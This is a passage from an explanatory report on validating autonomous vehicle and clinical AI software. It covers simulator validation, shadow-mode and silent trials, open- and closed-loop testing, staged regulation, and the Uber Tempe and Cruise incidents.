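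The team ran matching scenarios in up to four ways: in pure simulation; with the real car moving but receiving simulated sensor data; with the real car receiving real sensor data to which a computer had added virtual obstacles; and entirely in the real world. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| Course and driving system | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual obstacles added | Reality |
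|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy course, lidar | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy course, camera | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard course, lidar | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Hard course, camera | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Unfamiliar room, lidar | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, camera | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator underestimated the camera system's performance on the hard course and overestimated it in the unfamiliar room. A company that finds its simulator underestimates performance in one setting therefore can't assume the same of other settings and trust every simulated pass.

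Using a real car eliminated most of the movement errors, such as the simulated car's left turns, which had followed a circle 45% too tight. But the camera system failed every run on the hard course until it received real images. To check the lidar system, the team gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, and the real car then completed all eight runs. Perception had caused the failures, which the simulator's clean sensor data had hidden.

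The numbers are small, the car was a toy-sized model, and the simulator's graphics were not fully realistic, which may have exaggerated the gap. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems, to a different degree, with full-scale vehicles and industrial simulators.

How often such disagreements occur in industry is unknown. In the 2026 review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues found 107 that compared sensor data or perception and 96 that compared paths or driving behaviour. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight reported rates of passing, failing or disengagement. Most of the research tries to make simulation more realistic, but 15 of those studies included no real evaluation of whether the improvement had worked. More realistic images may not change how the van behaves.

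### How to validate a simulator

In 2019, Coley and colleagues proposed accrediting simulators whose developers had built them using the methods for safety-critical software and then shown a statistically significant correlation between their outputs and real observations. Regulators have since moved in this direction, for example with the credibility criteria in the draft UN regulation. But correlation alone is too weak a test, because a simulator whose braking distances are all 20% too short would still correlate perfectly with reality.

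The review suggests a stricter procedure, which starts from the decision that the simulator has to support. For the vans, this might be whether a software version passes the night-time pedestrian test. Engineers run the same software through matching scenes in the simulator and the yard, score both by the same rule, and count four outcomes: pass in both, fail in both, pass only in simulation, and fail only in simulation. A single agreement rate would not show how many disagreements were passes only in simulation, which are the dangerous kind. The scenes must also be different from those used to calibrate the simulator, or the comparison will make the simulator look more accurate than it is.

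It also helps to make predictions from the simulation before running physical tests. Euro NCAP's *Supporting Protocol Crash Protection Virtual Testing*, which concerns crash dummies rather than driving software, requires manufacturers to submit their simulation results at least two weeks beforehand, so they can't adjust the model to fit the outcome.

The choice of scenes matters most, because a simulator can match reality in nearly every ordinary scene and still be wrong in those where a small error determines whether there is a collision. Suppose a van travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs 20 metres to stop once its brakes engage, and the simulator leaves out a tenth-of-a-second delay before they engage, during which the van covers 1.4 metres. If a pedestrian appears 40 metres ahead, both the simulated van and the real one stop in time. If the pedestrian appears 21 metres ahead, the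 simulated van stops with a metre to spare, but the real one goes 40 centimetres too far. A validation set with 980 scenes of the first kind and 20 of the second would show 98% agreement even if the simulator were wrong in all 20.

The experiments fit this pattern. All four set-ups agreed perfectly on the easy indoor course, so a tester who stopped there would have judged the simulator valid. In California, the cases that were safe in simulation produced only one unsafe run, and it came from a case close to the unsafe ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want validation studies to report routine scenes separately from those near the boundary between pass and fail.

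Rare scenes can also involve conditions that never occur in ordinary ones, such as a skid, so a model calibrated on normal braking may not apply. Recordings of real traffic are limited too, because they only show how other drivers responded to the recorded car. If the van under test brakes earlier than that car did, the recording can't show how the driver behind would have reacted, so the simulation has to use an assumed reaction.

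Running more simulations does not solve these problems, because repetition averages out random variation but does not correct errors in the model. Agreement between two simulators is reassuring only if they don't share the same mistake, which they may, because developers often build them on similar assumptions about tyres, sensors and people.

The company should therefore spend its limited yard time on cases where a small error in the simulator could turn a pass into a failure. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend leaving the verdict open when a plausible error would change it and no physical test has settled it.

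The company can check the brakes and many of the sensor models in the yard. But it has to observe the streets to learn whether simulated pedestrians behave like the people on the vans' routes, and how often somebody steps out from between parked cars.

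## Running the system on live inputs without letting it act

Shadow mode lets the company observe those streets before its software controls a van. A person makes the deliveries as usual, and the software's plans go only into a log.

The mechanism that stops the system's plans from reaching the controls should not depend on the software under test. The research car described in *EDGAR* (2023), for example, has a mode in which the sensors and computers run while every interface to the steering, accelerator and brakes stays electronically disconnected.

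The driver can be a person or an automated system. Wang, Storms and Winner (2022), in *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*, propose running a virtual automated vehicle in the background while the physical one drives in manual or automated mode. Once the vans drive themselves, the company could run a new software version in shadow mode while the old version drives.

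### How the procedure works

1. Engineers connect the system to the inputs it will receive in use, with the same sensors, file formats and delays. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out that live data contain the true mix of cases and the variations in how staff take images, which archives may not.
2. They withhold the outputs from anyone who could act on them. If a surgeon sees the prediction, the surgeon's decision is no longer an independent comparison.
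3. They record each output with its time, its input and the software version.
4. They compare the outputs with what people decided.
5. They compare them with what happened later, such as a confirmed diagnosis.

The fifth step is easier in shadow mode than after release. Once staff act on a system's warnings, a doctor may respond to a correct warning by preventing the illness, which makes the warning look like a false alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which this effect could make successful models appear to get worse.

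A large fleet produces too much data to keep all of it. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Tesla runs software in shadow mode in customers' cars and has written more than 200 triggers that detect discrepancies in the software's predictions about surrounding objects. Saving data only when a trigger fires reduces storage but misses errors that cause no discrepancy, so testers also need a random sample.

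### A silent trial of a kidney model

Medicine has some of the clearest evidence that shadow mode, also called a silent trial, catches failures that earlier tests miss. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney has an obstruction that will need surgery. From August to December 2020, clinicians in Toronto treated patients as usual without seeing the predictions. A separate research team recorded the predictions and later collected the decisions on surgery.

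In the table, AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.50 is no better than chance. Sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model flags, and specificity is the share of unobstructed kidneys that it does not flag.

| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
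| Archived images held back from training | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after the repair | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

On live images, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. A tester who looked only for missed obstructions would have seen a perfect score.

The team first suspected that the poor performance came from differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the archive and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, since the archive held processed JPEGs and the live images were PNGs. When the team saved the live images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, performance recovered.

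The second silent trial is better evidence than the repaired score from the first, because the team developed the repair using the first trial's data. The retrained model still raised many false alarms. At the reported rates, it would flag about 73 of the second trial's 75 scans of obstructed kidneys and about 293 of the 636 scans of unobstructed ones, so only about one in five flagged scans would show an obstructed kidney.

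El Arab and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of clinical AI after development and found that strong results on old data frequently did not persist in prospective or external tests. Exceptions included a model that stayed stable while its testers monitored it in real time and hid its outputs from clinicians.

A pass in a silent trial can mean very different things. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a review in *Nature Health* that found no formal guidelines for silent trials and huge variation in how researchers run them. Some trials used measures with no clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting.

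A silent trial also can't show whether patients benefit, because nobody acts on the predictions. Doctors might ignore a correct warning or trust a wrong one. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as a step before prospective studies, ideally randomised ones, that measure the effect on patients.

### Errors that never accumulate

The kidney model makes one prediction per scan, and that prediction does not affect the next infant's scan. A driving system plans several times a second. When it is in control, each plan affects what its cameras record next, but in shadow mode the human driver's actions determine what they record.

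Suppose that each second the software would put the van two centimetres further left than the driver does. The log shows a series of two-centimetre errors, because the driver keeps the van in the middle of the lane. If the software were driving and never corrected the drift, the van would be 1.2 metres out of position after a minute. A good system would correct the drift, but testers can't tell from the log whether this one would, because the van was never out of position.

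Engineers call a test open-loop if the system's outputs don't affect its later inputs, and closed-loop if they do. Shadow mode is open-loop, as is scoring a system on recorded drives. Shadow mode checks some things that a recording may not, such as whether the van's computer keeps up with live data. But neither test shows how the system's actions would change its later inputs, so research comparing scores on recordings with scores in operation also shows how much shadow mode can miss.

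comma.ai, a company that develops driver-assistance software, found a large difference. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, compared three versions of its steering software. The version with the smallest average error on recorded drives (0.361, against 0.369 and 0.394) passed only 5 of 24 simulated tests of whether it would settle into its lane from a slightly wrong starting position. The other two passed all 24. They had trained in simulators where their own steering determined the next image, so they had practised recovering from their mistakes. comma.ai then deployed both in users' cars.

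In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues scored planners from 0 to 100 on how closely their plans matched recorded human drives, and then on how well the planners drove in a simulation with traffic that reacted to them. They found that the two kinds of score can move in opposite directions.

| Planner | Match with recorded drives | Driving in simulation |
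|---|---|---|
| Learned planner that receives no information about other road users | 86 | 54 |
| Car-following rules more than twenty years old | 38 | 77 |
| Improved version of those rules | 42 | 92 |
| Improved rules with a learned correction to the later part of each plan | 84 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's own drive | 100 | 80 |

The planner that received no information about other vehicles matched human driving better than any other planner in the comparison. Adding the learned correction to the improved rules doubled their score for matching human driving but did not improve the driving in simulation. The correction changed only the part of each plan more than two seconds ahead, and the simulated car replanned before it reached that part.

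A car that repeated its recorded movements scored 94 when the other vehicles also repeated theirs, but only 80 when they reacted, because the replayed car could not adjust to their new movements.

Better scoring of recorded drives reduces the problem. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, checks whether each plan would cause a collision, leave the road or make progress. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM scores and scores for driving in simulation, though they compared only eight systems. Distance from the human driver's path had no significant correlation with driving performance in a comparison of only seven systems.

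Even when the rank correlation is high, a system with a high score may drive badly. In *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), four systems produced acceptable plans for 86–95% of the turns in NAVSIM's recordings. When they had to drive through turns in simulators built from real recordings, they passed between 9% and 68%, depending on the system and the simulator. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%. One system's plans strayed more than a metre from the human's path in 2–3% of frames when it started from the human's position, and in 12% when it started from its own. The simulators may have caused some of the failures, since one system passed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another.

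Evidence from real cars is scarcer. *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* (2022) reports 17 test deployments on narrow rally roads in Estonia. Steering error on recorded drives had a correlation of −0.76 with the distance the car covered between safety-driver interventions, accounting for about 58% of the variation in that distance. Recorded drives are therefore useful for rejecting weak systems before they reach a road. But the researchers excluded interventions that happened at junctions or were caused by other traffic, the situations where reactions matter most.

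### When the driver gives the answer away

The driver's reactions can also leak into the software's inputs. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, found that a planner trained on human driving had learned to slow down when the car's acceleration reading showed that the driver had started to brake. In shadow mode, a van using such a planner would seem to be responding to pedestrians when it was only responding to the driver's braking, a cue it would lose without a driver.

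Zhu and colleagues exposed the problem by changing the acceleration reading while keeping the camera images the same. The company can make the same change in its own logs, but it should be careful about tuning the software to score better on those logs. In the same study, further training raised a planner's score on recorded drives from 0.698 to 0.809, but its success rate in simulated driving fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%.

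Simulation can partly show what would have happened if the software had acted, by continuing from the moment when its choice differs from the driver's. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) does this after a safety operator takes over. In its example, the operator gave way to an oncoming car before a left turn. The simulation continued with the software in control, and the software turned first while the oncoming car slowed down. The paper treats this as evidence that the software could have handled the turn, but that depends on whether the oncoming driver would have slowed down in reality.

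### People as an imperfect standard

Comparing the system's decisions with people's assumes that the people's decisions were right. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons eventually operated, but they acknowledge that the decision to operate depends on patients' preferences, surgeons' judgement and changing guidelines. If surgeons operate too readily, a model that copies them scores higher than one that identifies the unnecessary operations.

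Drivers often have more than one good option. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that scores on recorded drives often penalise valid alternatives. In one of Dauner and colleagues' examples, the old car-following rules chose a different lane from the human and stayed on the road throughout, but scored low on how closely they matched the human's driving.

Agreement can also mislead. If the driver passes a cyclist too closely and the software would have done the same, the log will contain no discrepancy. The second version of NAVSIM does not penalise a plan for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke. This allows for justified exceptions, such as crossing a line to get round a parked lorry, but it also leaves shared mistakes unpenalised. The company should therefore measure the gap to the cyclist directly and have people review a sample of agreements as well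 as the disagreements.

When a system runs on live inputs without acting, testers often have no outcome to check its decisions against. If a van's driver brakes for a child and the software would not have braked, engineers have to calculate whether the van would have hit the child, assuming the child kept walking.

### Privacy

Shadow mode still collects data about the people around the system. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a shadow-mode evaluation in Britain's National Health Service. The researchers anonymised all the data to comply with data protection law, and local governance teams could approve the work because it left patients' care unchanged.

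Anonymity is harder to protect on a street, where the vans' cameras film faces, number plates and front doors, and passers-by have no practical way to refuse. A shadow test may also need more data than the vehicle used before. *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024) warns that new software modules can gain access to previously inaccessible sensor data. *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car* (2026), a study of Tesla users, suggests opt-in testing as one alternative to mandatory monitoring, but a driver can't opt in for pedestrians.

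The company could blur faces before it stores the video, but it should log the software's decisions on the original images first. Blurring might change what the software detects, much as the file format changed the kidney model's predictions.

### What the vans' logs can settle

Shadow mode works best for testing claims about what the software perceives and what it would do next. From the logs, testers can check whether the sensors and computer cope with the actual routes, whether the software detects the pedestrians that reviewers find in the video, and whether it plans to enter a closed road. They can also measure how often people step out from between parked cars, the figure they need for the weighted simulation.

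If the company's ten vans already make deliveries with human drivers, they can collect this evidence without any extra risk to the public. If together they drive 250,000 kilometres a year and meet one police officer directing traffic every 10,000 kilometres, they would meet about 25 officers a year. If the software read all 25 correctly, the company could be 95% confident that the software's error rate was below about 11%. That is weak evidence for a safety-critical skill, but far better than a ten-day trial could provide.

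The logs become much less informative once the software would have acted differently from the driver, as with the detour round a closed road. Engineers can count how often the software would have braked hard for no reason, but they can't count how often the car behind would then have hit the van.

Shadow mode therefore can't establish that the vans stay in their lane for a whole shift, that they recover from their own mistakes, that other drivers cope with them, or that they crash no more often than vans with human drivers. Simulators and closed courses can provide some evidence on the first two. The company has to let the software drive in real traffic to learn how it affects other drivers and how often it crashes.

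## Deciding whether to expose the public, and how far

When the company tests its driving software in traffic, a mistake can injure somebody who has never heard of the test. So the company has to show that it can't learn the same things more safely, and then decide how tightly to restrict the test.

### The case for testing among the public

Some situations turn up only in real traffic. Reason Foundation's *The Critical Role of On-Road Testing for Automated Vehicle Development* reports on a panel where Chris Urmson, a former head of Google's self-driving car project, said developers record traffic with human-driven cars, run the recordings through simulators to multiply the difficult moments, and then validate the software on public roads. Chris Gerdes of Stanford University added that without road tests, his team won't know how wrong its models are. Gerdes's point is sound, even though the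 Reason Foundation is a free-market think tank that argues against stricter rules for road tests and Urmson runs a company that needs to test on public roads.

However, a person drives the car in the first part of Urmson's procedure. Recordings and shadow mode can supply many unknown situations without putting software in control. The argument for putting it in control is strongest for situations that the software causes, such as an impatient driver overtaking a van on a bend because the software is driving it slowly.

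Delay can also lead to deaths that the system would have prevented. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the American research institute RAND, summarises *The Enemy of Good*, a study by RAND's Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one scenario, Americans can buy autonomous cars from 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators insist on near perfection, sales start in 2040, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined.

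The difference between the two scenarios is 520,000 lives, or 26,000 for each year of delay, so the argument is a serious one. But it depends on the cars already being safer than human drivers, and a company starting road tests doesn't know whether its vehicles are. A 10% improvement is also very hard to detect. If human-driven vans crash once every 500,000 kilometres and the company's vans crash 10% less often, the company would need to drive about 135 million kilometres for an even chance of showing any improvement with 95% confidence, which would take its ten vans more than 500 years. RAND acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car was safer than a human driver.

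Kalra thinks the right policy lies between the two scenarios, because a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry. (Her spouse was president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle developer, but RAND says he had no influence on the study.) The figures are a good reason not to demand perfection before cars go on sale. They support road tests only to the extent that the tests bring a good system into use sooner.

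### The case against, and the replies

Unlike a patient in a drug trial, a cyclist on the vans' route does not give informed consent, and can leave the trial only by avoiding the street. The company saves on wages and the shops get their parcels, but the cyclist may gain nothing, or at most safer roads in a few years if the vans turn out well. RAND's totals don't show whether the people who die early on belong to the groups that benefit later.

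London and Danks accept that the lack of consent is a legitimate objection to their proposal. They reply that some learning has to happen in the real world under any set of rules, and that a regulator with the power to adjust or halt the "experiment" can act for the public. They say this "somewhat mitigates" the problem. That seems about right, because a regulator can provide some of the protection that consent gives a patient but can't let each person choose whether to take part.

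Road users already face risks they never agreed to, such as those from learner drivers. This could help justify testing on public roads, but only if the test adds no more danger than a learner does, so the comparison supports strict limits.

Exposing people to a hazard is harder to defend when the developer already knows about it and could stage it elsewhere. In 2018 an automated Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road away from a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians, but its software could not predict that anyone would cross there. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, later recreated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle to test the standard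 car's own emergency braking. Uber could have run much the same test on its software before the crash.

Some safety campaigners want no road tests until detailed national standards exist. The Reason Foundation replies that standards bodies are still writing those standards and will probably need test data to do so. That is a fair objection to a ban, but it doesn't rule out a review before testing starts. The NTSB recommended that developers submit a safety assessment to the federal regulator, and that Arizona approve each developer's plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators before granting a permit. A regulator can judge whether a company's plan for keeping operators attentive is credible before deciding how safe a finished vehicle must be.

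The company should therefore have to say what it expects to learn on the street and why it can't learn that from the yard or the shadow-mode logs. It can justify street testing to learn how the vans affect other drivers, but not to learn whether they stop for a pedestrian at night.

### Three phases of testing

London and Danks propose to regulate autonomous vehicles in stages, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs.

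| Phase | Setting | Purpose | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early** | Simulation and carefully controlled physical sites | Find failure points, survey the situations the vehicle might meet, and settle which combination of hardware, software and assumptions to test | Developers believe the vehicle can handle the situations they anticipate, and can give the regulator full information about it |
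| **Transitional** | Real settings under close monitoring | Check the anticipated situations and discover others, moving from easy conditions to hard ones | Developers believe, and the regulator agrees, that the vehicle can operate independently in its intended area |
| **Confirmatory** | Real settings, at first with trained engineers supervising | Confirm that the vehicle recognises the full range of situations, and measure its reliability over an adequate period | London and Danks name no end point; monitoring continues after approval |

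In the early phase, developers also model the conditions they have tested to predict where performance will get worse. Once the vehicle reaches real streets, they count how often it meets something the model did not predict. For the vans, this count would be a better guide to readiness than kilometres driven, because unexpected events are likely to coincide with failures.

London and Danks are vague about the exit conditions. They admit that deciding when a vehicle is ready will be "quite tricky" and would leave the decision to deliberation and public comment. They suggest that the regulator could set benchmarks, such as a tolerable accident rate or a number of driving hours without human intervention, and approve the vehicle only for contexts where it meets them.

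*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, which Danks co-authored, develops the scheme further. The regulator keeps a list of permitted pairs of use and context and revises it as evidence comes in, rather than setting a test to pass once. A system can move back a phase as well as forward.

The paper's example is a delivery drone that has to land on the spot if it loses its wireless connection, and might come down on a delivery robot. The model has two unknowns, the probability *p*₁ that the drone loses its connection and the probability *p*₂ that it regains it. The designers first assume the two are equal, and calculate that the drone will complete its task without hitting the robot at least 93% of the time. If field tests show that *p*₁ and *p*₂ differ, the designers return to the early phase and recalculate.

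They might decide to allow flights only where *p*₁ is at most 0.15. A suburb could meet this condition while a city, where concrete buildings weaken the signal, does not. The designers could then fit a better radio, add signal towers, or route the drone between rooftops where it can land safely. With the rooftop route, success no longer depends on either probability, but the drone may have to wait so long that battery life becomes the limit. These results come from calculations on a simple grid, not a trial with a real drone, but they show how a failed condition can lead to a narrower permit or a design change instead of a refusal.

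In the paper's transitional testing phase, engineers also deliberately put the system into hard situations to find its limits. Doing this on a public street would increase the danger to everyone nearby. For the drone, the paper suggests realistic simulations linked to hardware, or a controlled site. In confirmatory testing, engineers also look for cases where the system works as designed but users have a different idea of success. For example, a van that waits for a perfectly safe gap might block a shop's loading bay for twenty minutes.

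### How far the comparison with drug trials holds

The paper says that regulators can't apply the FDA's procedures directly to autonomous systems, and cites them only as evidence that staged approval can work. The comparison is reasonable in that regulators in both cases face a new product whose effects depend on many unknown factors and must keep monitoring it after approval, but it fails in several other respects.

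Researchers in a drug trial can attribute a difference between two groups to the drug because chance decided who received it. Neither paper discusses random assignment. The company could get part of the benefit by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether software or a person drives each van, on the same routes. It could then fairly compare how often drivers behind the two groups of vans brake hard. It would learn almost nothing about crashes, because at one per 500,000 kilometres the whole fleet would average one every two years. The two groups also share the road, so a driver annoyed by a slow van in one group may drive aggressively around a van in the other.

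Other forms of approval can only partly replace the consent of the people exposed to a test. The shopkeepers can agree to take part, and the city can hold a hearing, but a council's approval doesn't mean that everyone who crosses the road has agreed.

Driving software also keeps changing after it is tested, whereas the tablet sold in a pharmacy is the same product as the one in the trial. Uber simulated the March 2018 Tempe crash with its software from that September. According to the NTSB, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The simulation was Uber's own, but it suggests that a test of the March version could reveal little about the September one.

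*Dynamic Certification* concedes that there seems to be no stable model to test when a system learns in use. It proposes a model with adjustable parameters, like *p*₁ and *p*₂, which testers refine as they go. This helps when a change to the system affects something that a parameter describes, but less when engineers replace the software that recognises pedestrians.

The company could freeze its software for the confirmatory phase, which would make the results easier to interpret. But if it found a dangerous fault in the second week, it would have to repair it and lose the comparison, because it shouldn't keep driving among the public with a known fault. It should therefore plan from the start for a possible repeat of the phase.

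### The limits a regulator can set

Most limits make a test safer by removing some of the conditions that the company wants to learn about.

| Limit | Risk it reduces | What it hides from the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| **Place:** fixed routes | Engineers can study the junctions in advance and leave out the worst | Whether the van copes on streets its engineers have not studied |
| **Hours:** daylight, outside the school run | Fewer people are about, and they are easier to see | Darkness, low sun and crowds |
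| **Weather:** dry days only | Skids and obscured sensors | Performance in rain, and on wet roads after it |
| **Fleet size:** ten vans | A shared fault endangers fewer people before someone notices it | Rare events, and what happens when many vans meet |
| **Speed:** at most 40 km/h | Shorter stopping distances and less violent impacts | Whether the sensors see far enough for faster roads |
| **Supervision:** a safety operator on board | The operator may prevent a crash | What the van would have done alone |
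| **Duration:** ten working days | Total exposure before a review | Rare events, other seasons, and operators' declining attention |
| **Reporting:** prompt notice of crashes | The regulator can act before the fault harms somebody else | Events outside the definition of a reportable one |
| **Stopping rules:** a pause after set events | Further harm once there are warning signs | Whether the events were a run of bad luck or a lasting problem |

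A limit can create extra work. If the vans may drive only in dry weather, a person or a system has to detect when rain starts and get every van off the road safely, and the company has to test that process too.

Some limits can partly replace others. In its 2018 guidance, Pennsylvania asked developers who wanted to test above 25 miles an hour (40 km/h) to put a second operator in the front or give a single operator extra training. The company should relax its limits one at a time. If it extends the hours and the routes in the same week and near-collisions double, it won't know which change was responsible.

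Reporting rules can distort the behavior being reported. California required developers to report each year how often their systems disengaged. The NTSB notes that critics warned a developer could improve its figures by making its system hand over control less readily, which might make the test more dangerous. A cautious developer whose system disengages at the first sign of trouble would report worse figures.

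A stopping rule needs a carefully chosen threshold. Suppose the company considers one near-collision per 10,000 kilometres acceptable, and its vans cover that distance in a ten-day trial. If it stops at the first near-collision, it has a 63% chance of halting vans that have exactly the acceptable rate. If it waits for the third, this chance falls to 8%, and the rule would still halt vans with five times the acceptable rate 88% of the time. However, waiting for the third means that two groups of bystanders have a narrow escape before the trial stops. For a serious injury that a van may have caused, the only defensible rule is to stop after the first.

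### Tempe, 2018: supervision without attention

Uber's test car was a modified Volvo that drove itself around a mapped loop of 11.2 miles (18 kilometres). The NTSB reconstructed what happened as a woman pushed a bicycle across the road at night:

1. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle.
2. The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and other. At each change the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path.
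3. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. By design, it then suppressed hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take over.
4. When that second ended, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard merely to soften an impact.
5. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour (63 km/h).

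The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. An attentive driver would have had enough time to respond, between two and four seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it identified were Uber's weak safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs.

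Uber had relied on the operator while removing other safeguards. It disabled the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking because their radar might interfere with its own system. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The reviews they did between April 2017 and February 2018 identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones.

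People are poor at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, and they get worse as failures become rarer, a tendency psychologists call automation complacency. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times by the time of the crash, so restricting where they drove may have reduced one danger but increased complacency. If a van's dangerous errors become ten times rarer but its operator misses one in ten of them instead of one in a hundred, the danger to the public is unchanged.

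A permit that only requires an operator is therefore not enough. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking switched on, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also restricted testing to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour, where a car has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45. Uber reported that its software no longer suppressed emergency braking and that this had caused no increase in false alarms. Because of the new speed limit, that result is weak evidence about false alarms on a road like the one in Tempe.

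### San Francisco, 2023: a regulator without the facts

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco. This was a commercial service under a permit and no longer a test, but the state's safeguards still depended on what the company reported.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles an hour. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video that Cruise showed the department the next day ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention the second movement. The department learned of it from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. It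 suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October because of both the car's behaviour and the omission.

Cruise (2024) later published an investigation in which the law firm Quinn Emanuel disputes part of this. The lawyers concluded that Cruise had meant to play the full video to officials and let the "video speak for itself", but that poor internet connections had probably disrupted the playback in three meetings. They could not determine which video the department saw. More than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before the meetings, yet nobody pointed it out to the officials. The lawyers found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision, and that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead.

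There are reasons to treat that last finding with caution. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and that its report omits GM's internal discussions. The lawyers also interviewed 88 current and former Cruise staff and contractors, but none of the regulators. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving the federal road safety regulator a false record of the crash (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The disputed meeting was with a different agency, but the charge is hard to reconcile with a mere failure to speak up. According to Newsday, Cruise also agreed to a separate $1.5 million penalty for not fully reporting the crash.

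Cruise said this was the first time in more than five million miles that one of its cars had injured a pedestrian. Cruise had not learned from those miles what a car would do with a person trapped underneath. It kept its California permit for 22 days after the crash, and for the first eleven the department did not have the full video. A month after the crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

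This weakens London and Danks's reply about consent, because a regulator can't halt an experiment on the public's behalf if it doesn't know what has happened. Their proposed regulator could compel a developer to disclose all its data. The permit for the ten vans could require the company to send, within a day of any collision, the complete recording from before the first contact until someone has moved the van away, and a written account of every movement the van made. The rest of the fleet would stay at the depot until the regulator had both.

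## How the law limits real-world tests

The company can voluntarily offer a regulator any of these limits, but the law already imposes some. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 has the broadest rules, covering AI in products, workplaces and public services. Road-traffic law also requires separate permits for driverless vehicles, and these vary widely between countries.

### Where the AI Act starts to apply

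Most testing in sanitized environments falls outside the EU AI Act. Article 2(8), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a system on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment.

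A public street meets this definition. The company's fenced yard, with its dummy pedestrian, presumably counts as a simulated environment. Shadow mode is harder to classify. A silent trial in a hospital, for example, uses real patients' scans but does not affect their treatment, and the definition doesn't mention such cases.

The rules on real-world tests apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the procedure depends on which annex covers the system. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as software that filters job applicants. Annex I lists product laws. Its Section A includes the laws on medical devices, and its Section B includes those on vehicles and aviation, where the sector's own regulators keep most control. The vans' driving software would very probably be high-risk under Section B, because its failure could injure people.

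### Supervised sandboxes

In an AI regulatory sandbox, a public authority supervises a company while it develops and tests a system for a limited time. The testing can include a limited real-world phase, so a sandbox in this legal sense is not necessarily a sanitized environment.

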